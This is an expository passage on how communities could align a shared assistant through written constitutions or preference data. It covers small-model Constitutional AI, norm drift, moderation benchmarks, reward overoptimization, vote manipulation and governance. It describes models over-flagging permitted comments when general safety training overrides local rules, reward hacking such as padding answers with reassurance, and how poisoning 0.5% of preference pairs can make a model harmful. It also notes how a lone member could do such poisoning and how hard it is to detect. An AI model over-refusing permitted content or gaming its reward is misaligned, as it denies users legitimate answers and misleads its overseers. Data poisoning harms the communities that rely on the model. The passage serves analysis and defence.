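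A community can run its own assistant more cheaply on a small model, but a small model may be less able to apply a constitution. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied Constitutional AI to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Attacks designed to provoke harmful answers succeeded 40.8% less often, but helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%. The final model also showed signs of collapse, in which training on a model's own flawed output degrades it. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke, 2025) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters criticise and revise their own answers. The Llama-based models became much less harmful, while the others improved less. These results fit Bai and colleagues' original finding that models identify harm better as they become more capable. Today's small models are better than those tested, but a community should still check that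 its chosen model can apply the constitution before training on its judgments.

### When norms change

Norms also move after training ends. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model. Each person has values $V$, and each person's assistant has a picture of those values, $M$. The values that best suit current conditions are $E$. These change according to

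$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards its picture of them, $w$ is how quickly people adapt to their surroundings, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, people end up trailing behind them by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

With the paper's default settings ($w = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $v = 0.002$), people trail by 0.04 if the assistant has no pull and by 0.08 with the default pull of 0.1. At that pull, the gap shrinks to 0.048 if the assistant updates five times as fast, and keeps growing if it never updates.

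The model's equations imply that after a sudden change, the remaining error halves about every 32 steps with a pull of 0.1, and about every 89 steps with a pull of 0.5. In a 150-step simulation, the strongly influenced population was still far from the new norm at the end. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trap, though their stability proof shows that people would eventually recover if conditions stopped changing.

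For a forum, $\lambda$ corresponds roughly to how often the developers update the assistant. A constitution and a preference dataset both go out of date between updates, although members can usually amend a sentence sooner than they can replace old votes. Beltoft and colleagues draw on living constitutionalism, the legal view that constitutional law should respond to changing circumstances and values. The model gives them some support, since its worst case is a constitution that nobody revises.

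A single fixed constitution for everyone also pulls groups' values towards the centre. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1, and an assistant that gives equal weight to the user and a neutral constitution at 0. With the default settings, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never influence each other. If each group wrote its own constitution, it would avoid this pull.

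These results all come from equations and simulations, not data from real people or assistants. The model also assumes that conditions always move in a direction people ought to follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a strong anchor could be protective if, for example, society were abandoning human rights.

### Following a rule that differs from the usual one

Amending a constitution helps only if the model follows the new text. Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested in *GMP* whether more than 20 models could apply unfamiliar moderation rules. They judged each of 2,000 comments under four sets of rules for different settings. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed, so an insult could be acceptable in an esports chat but a violation in a shopping review. The table gives the average F1 of six of the models, first with the rules alone and then with two worked examples added.

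| Setting | What the rules forbid | Rules only | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | All insults, immoral behaviour, some hate | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| News livestream | Immoral behaviour, some hate, class discrimination | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Esports chat | Some hate, insults about gender, disability discrimination | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Coding discussion | All hate, some prejudice, insults about appearance | 0.45 | 0.53 |

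Models did best where the rules resembled ordinary standards of politeness. In the esports chat, they often flagged comments that sounded offensive but broke no rule. One comment mocked a man for being a millennial who couldn't deal with people in person. DeepSeek-R1 marked it as a violation, even though the rules permitted prejudice about age. Dong and colleagues attribute such errors to safety training that overrides the local rule.

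The measure may explain part of the difference between settings, because F1 tends to be higher when violations are common, and a ban on all insults produces many more violations than a ban on a few kinds of hate. Most of the labels came from three language models, which were also tested, and human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed. The rules varied by setting but not over time. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

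The benchmark includes no model trained on a community's preferences. Such a model would have no written rule to replace, so it would presumably keep applying the old norm until it received new labels. The improvement from two examples, largest in the coding forum, suggests a community should publish a few decided cases with any amendment.

### Wrong labels and badly worded principles

Members who supply preferences sometimes click the wrong answer or misread one. Random errors like these weaken the measured preference without reversing it. Suppose 90% of members prefer the sourced answer but 20% of labels are wrong. The sourced answer then wins 74% of comparisons, because $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and its lead in reward falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. More labels make the estimate steadier, but they don't correct errors that all favor the same kind of answer, as when readers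 who can't check sources choose whichever answer has more footnotes.

Training then exploits whatever the reward model has got wrong. An answer's score is partly its real quality and partly error, and the harder training pushes for high scores, the more it selects for the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its choices. When they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, true quality followed

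$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

where $d$ measures the distance from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Quality rises until $d = a/2b$ and then falls, although the score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, which is a warning for small communities.

Constitutional AI has the same weakness because it also trains a reward model. Excessive training led Bai and colleagues' assistant to pad its answers with reassurance. Putting the constitution in the prompt avoids this problem.

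A badly worded principle causes a different kind of error. The judge model repeats it wherever the principle seems to apply, so collecting more AI labels would not correct it. Suppose one of a forum's ten principles is "choose the answer with more sources", and the other nine are irrelevant to simple factual questions. If the judge picks the answer with more sources 90% of the time under that principle and 50% of the time under each of the others, the average is 54%. That gives a reward gap of only 0.16, but with a drift penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by about five.

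Mistakes scattered through 5,000 preference pairs do less damage individually, but they are harder to trace than one bad sentence.

### Coordinated votes and corrupted labels

People may also supply misleading input on purpose. Group-aware consensus protects small groups by letting them keep a statement's score low, but an organised faction can exploit this. In the earlier example of 100 readers and 20 experts, the principle requiring sources won by 0.51 to 0.40. If ten more participants counted as experts and all opposed it, its score would fall to 0.35 and it would lose. Those ten would be under 8% of voters, and 65% of all voters would still support the principle.

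Members can manipulate a vote without fake accounts. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every voting rule that always picks one winner from three or more possible outcomes, except dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely. The theorem applies whether members vote on principles or on answers.

Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in 2024 that corrupting the labels on as little as 0.5% of the preference data could make a DPO-trained model behave harmfully, whereas earlier attacks on RLHF with a separate reward model had needed at least 4%. They chose the most damaging pairs, so accidental errors at the same rate would do far less harm. Still, 0.5% of a 5,000-pair dataset is 25 pairs, which one community member could supply in an afternoon.

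The two methods differ mainly in how easily members can detect manipulation. If a faction captures the drafting process, every member can read the resulting principle and vote to remove it. Corrupted labels are harder to detect because they produce no written rule to inspect, and the model may behave normally on most questions. A community using preference data therefore needs more safeguards. It can limit how many pairs each person judges, have several members judge the same pairs, and compare the dataset with a smaller one from trusted members before training. For written principles, a final vote by established members on the finished text would catch much of the manipulation that an open consultation lets through.

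### Disagreement inside the community

Even when members give honest and accurate input, combining it into one standard will leave some of them without the outcome they wanted. Social-choice theorists measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the average satisfaction the best available option would give to the average satisfaction the chosen option gives. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best option.

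Suppose 60% of a forum's members are readers who rate short answers 0.6 and sourced essays 0.5, and 40% are experts who rate short answers 0 and sourced essays 1. Average satisfaction is 0.70 with essays and 0.36 with short answers. A majority vote counts which answer each member prefers but not how strongly, so short answers win and members get about half the satisfaction they could have had.

Preference pairs can reveal some of this, because people with a weak preference choose inconsistently. Assume that each member chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula of their own, in which $s$ sets how decisively a difference in satisfaction affects their choice:

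$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(u_A - u_B)\big)$$

If $s$ is 5, readers pick the short answer only 62% of the time, and essays win 62% of all comparisons. If $s$ is 50, readers pick the short answer 99% of the time, and it wins overall. When people are more decisive, their choices show less about how strongly they feel.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove a general version of this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). Under the same assumption about how people choose, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $s/2$ when $s$ is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that no alternative can beat in more than half of comparisons, achieves that limit. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $s$. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, their distortion can grow exponentially with $s$ or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare.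 These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower on ordinary data. Group-robust training doesn't help unless the data identify the factions within a forum.

Voting on written principles has the same problem. "Agree" and "disagree" votes contain no more information about strength of feeling than a choice between two answers, and they lack the inconsistency across repeated choices that can indicate how strongly people feel. Group-aware consensus would help the experts in this example if the software recognised them as a group, but it would also help a small group with only mild feelings about the issue.

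People who write principles can add new options, an advantage that distortion doesn't measure because it compares a method's choice only with the best of the available options. The experts could explain that they object to missing sources, not brevity, and the forum could adopt short answers with sources. A preference dataset would lead to that compromise only if someone had included such answers among the candidates.

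### Local norms and general standards

Sometimes a whole community disagrees with the standards that a model's developer applies to everyone. A forum might vote overwhelmingly for an assistant that ridicules an ethnic minority, and either method could encode that preference accurately.

One argument for a fixed minimum is that it protects people who have no vote. The targets of the ridicule may not belong to the forum, and members from the minority may have left because of it. A minimum also limits the damage from a captured vote or a corrupted dataset, since the model won't do some things whatever the input. It can also stay in place if a community's norms deteriorate, a protective effect that Tomašev and colleagues concede. Even the permissive rules in Dong and colleagues' benchmark forbid hatred based on sexual orientation in all four settings.

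The objection is that whoever writes the minimum will write their own norms into it. Two people led the writing of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, with contributions from colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models, but the document shapes the model's behaviour for users everywhere. *C3AI* cites research in which a Claude model trained on Anthropic's principles tended to endorse Western views. A minimum can also reach further than its writers intend. When DeepSeek-R1 flagged the joke about millennials, it applied a general standard of offensiveness that the local rules had set aside.

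Both arguments have force, but the objection applies mostly to a broad minimum. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a constitution that sets a boundary and penalises only what falls outside it, instead of drawing everyone towards one point. A short list of prohibitions on serious harm to other people would leave r/AskHistorians and r/History free to disagree about everything in their rules. A rule such as "Be inoffensive" would restrict them, because historians have to quote offensive sources. Whoever writes the minimum would still be imposing some norms, so they should publish their reasons and let communities challenge particular prohibitions. When testing a model, developers should also count both the permitted local answers it refuses and the forbidden ones it gives.
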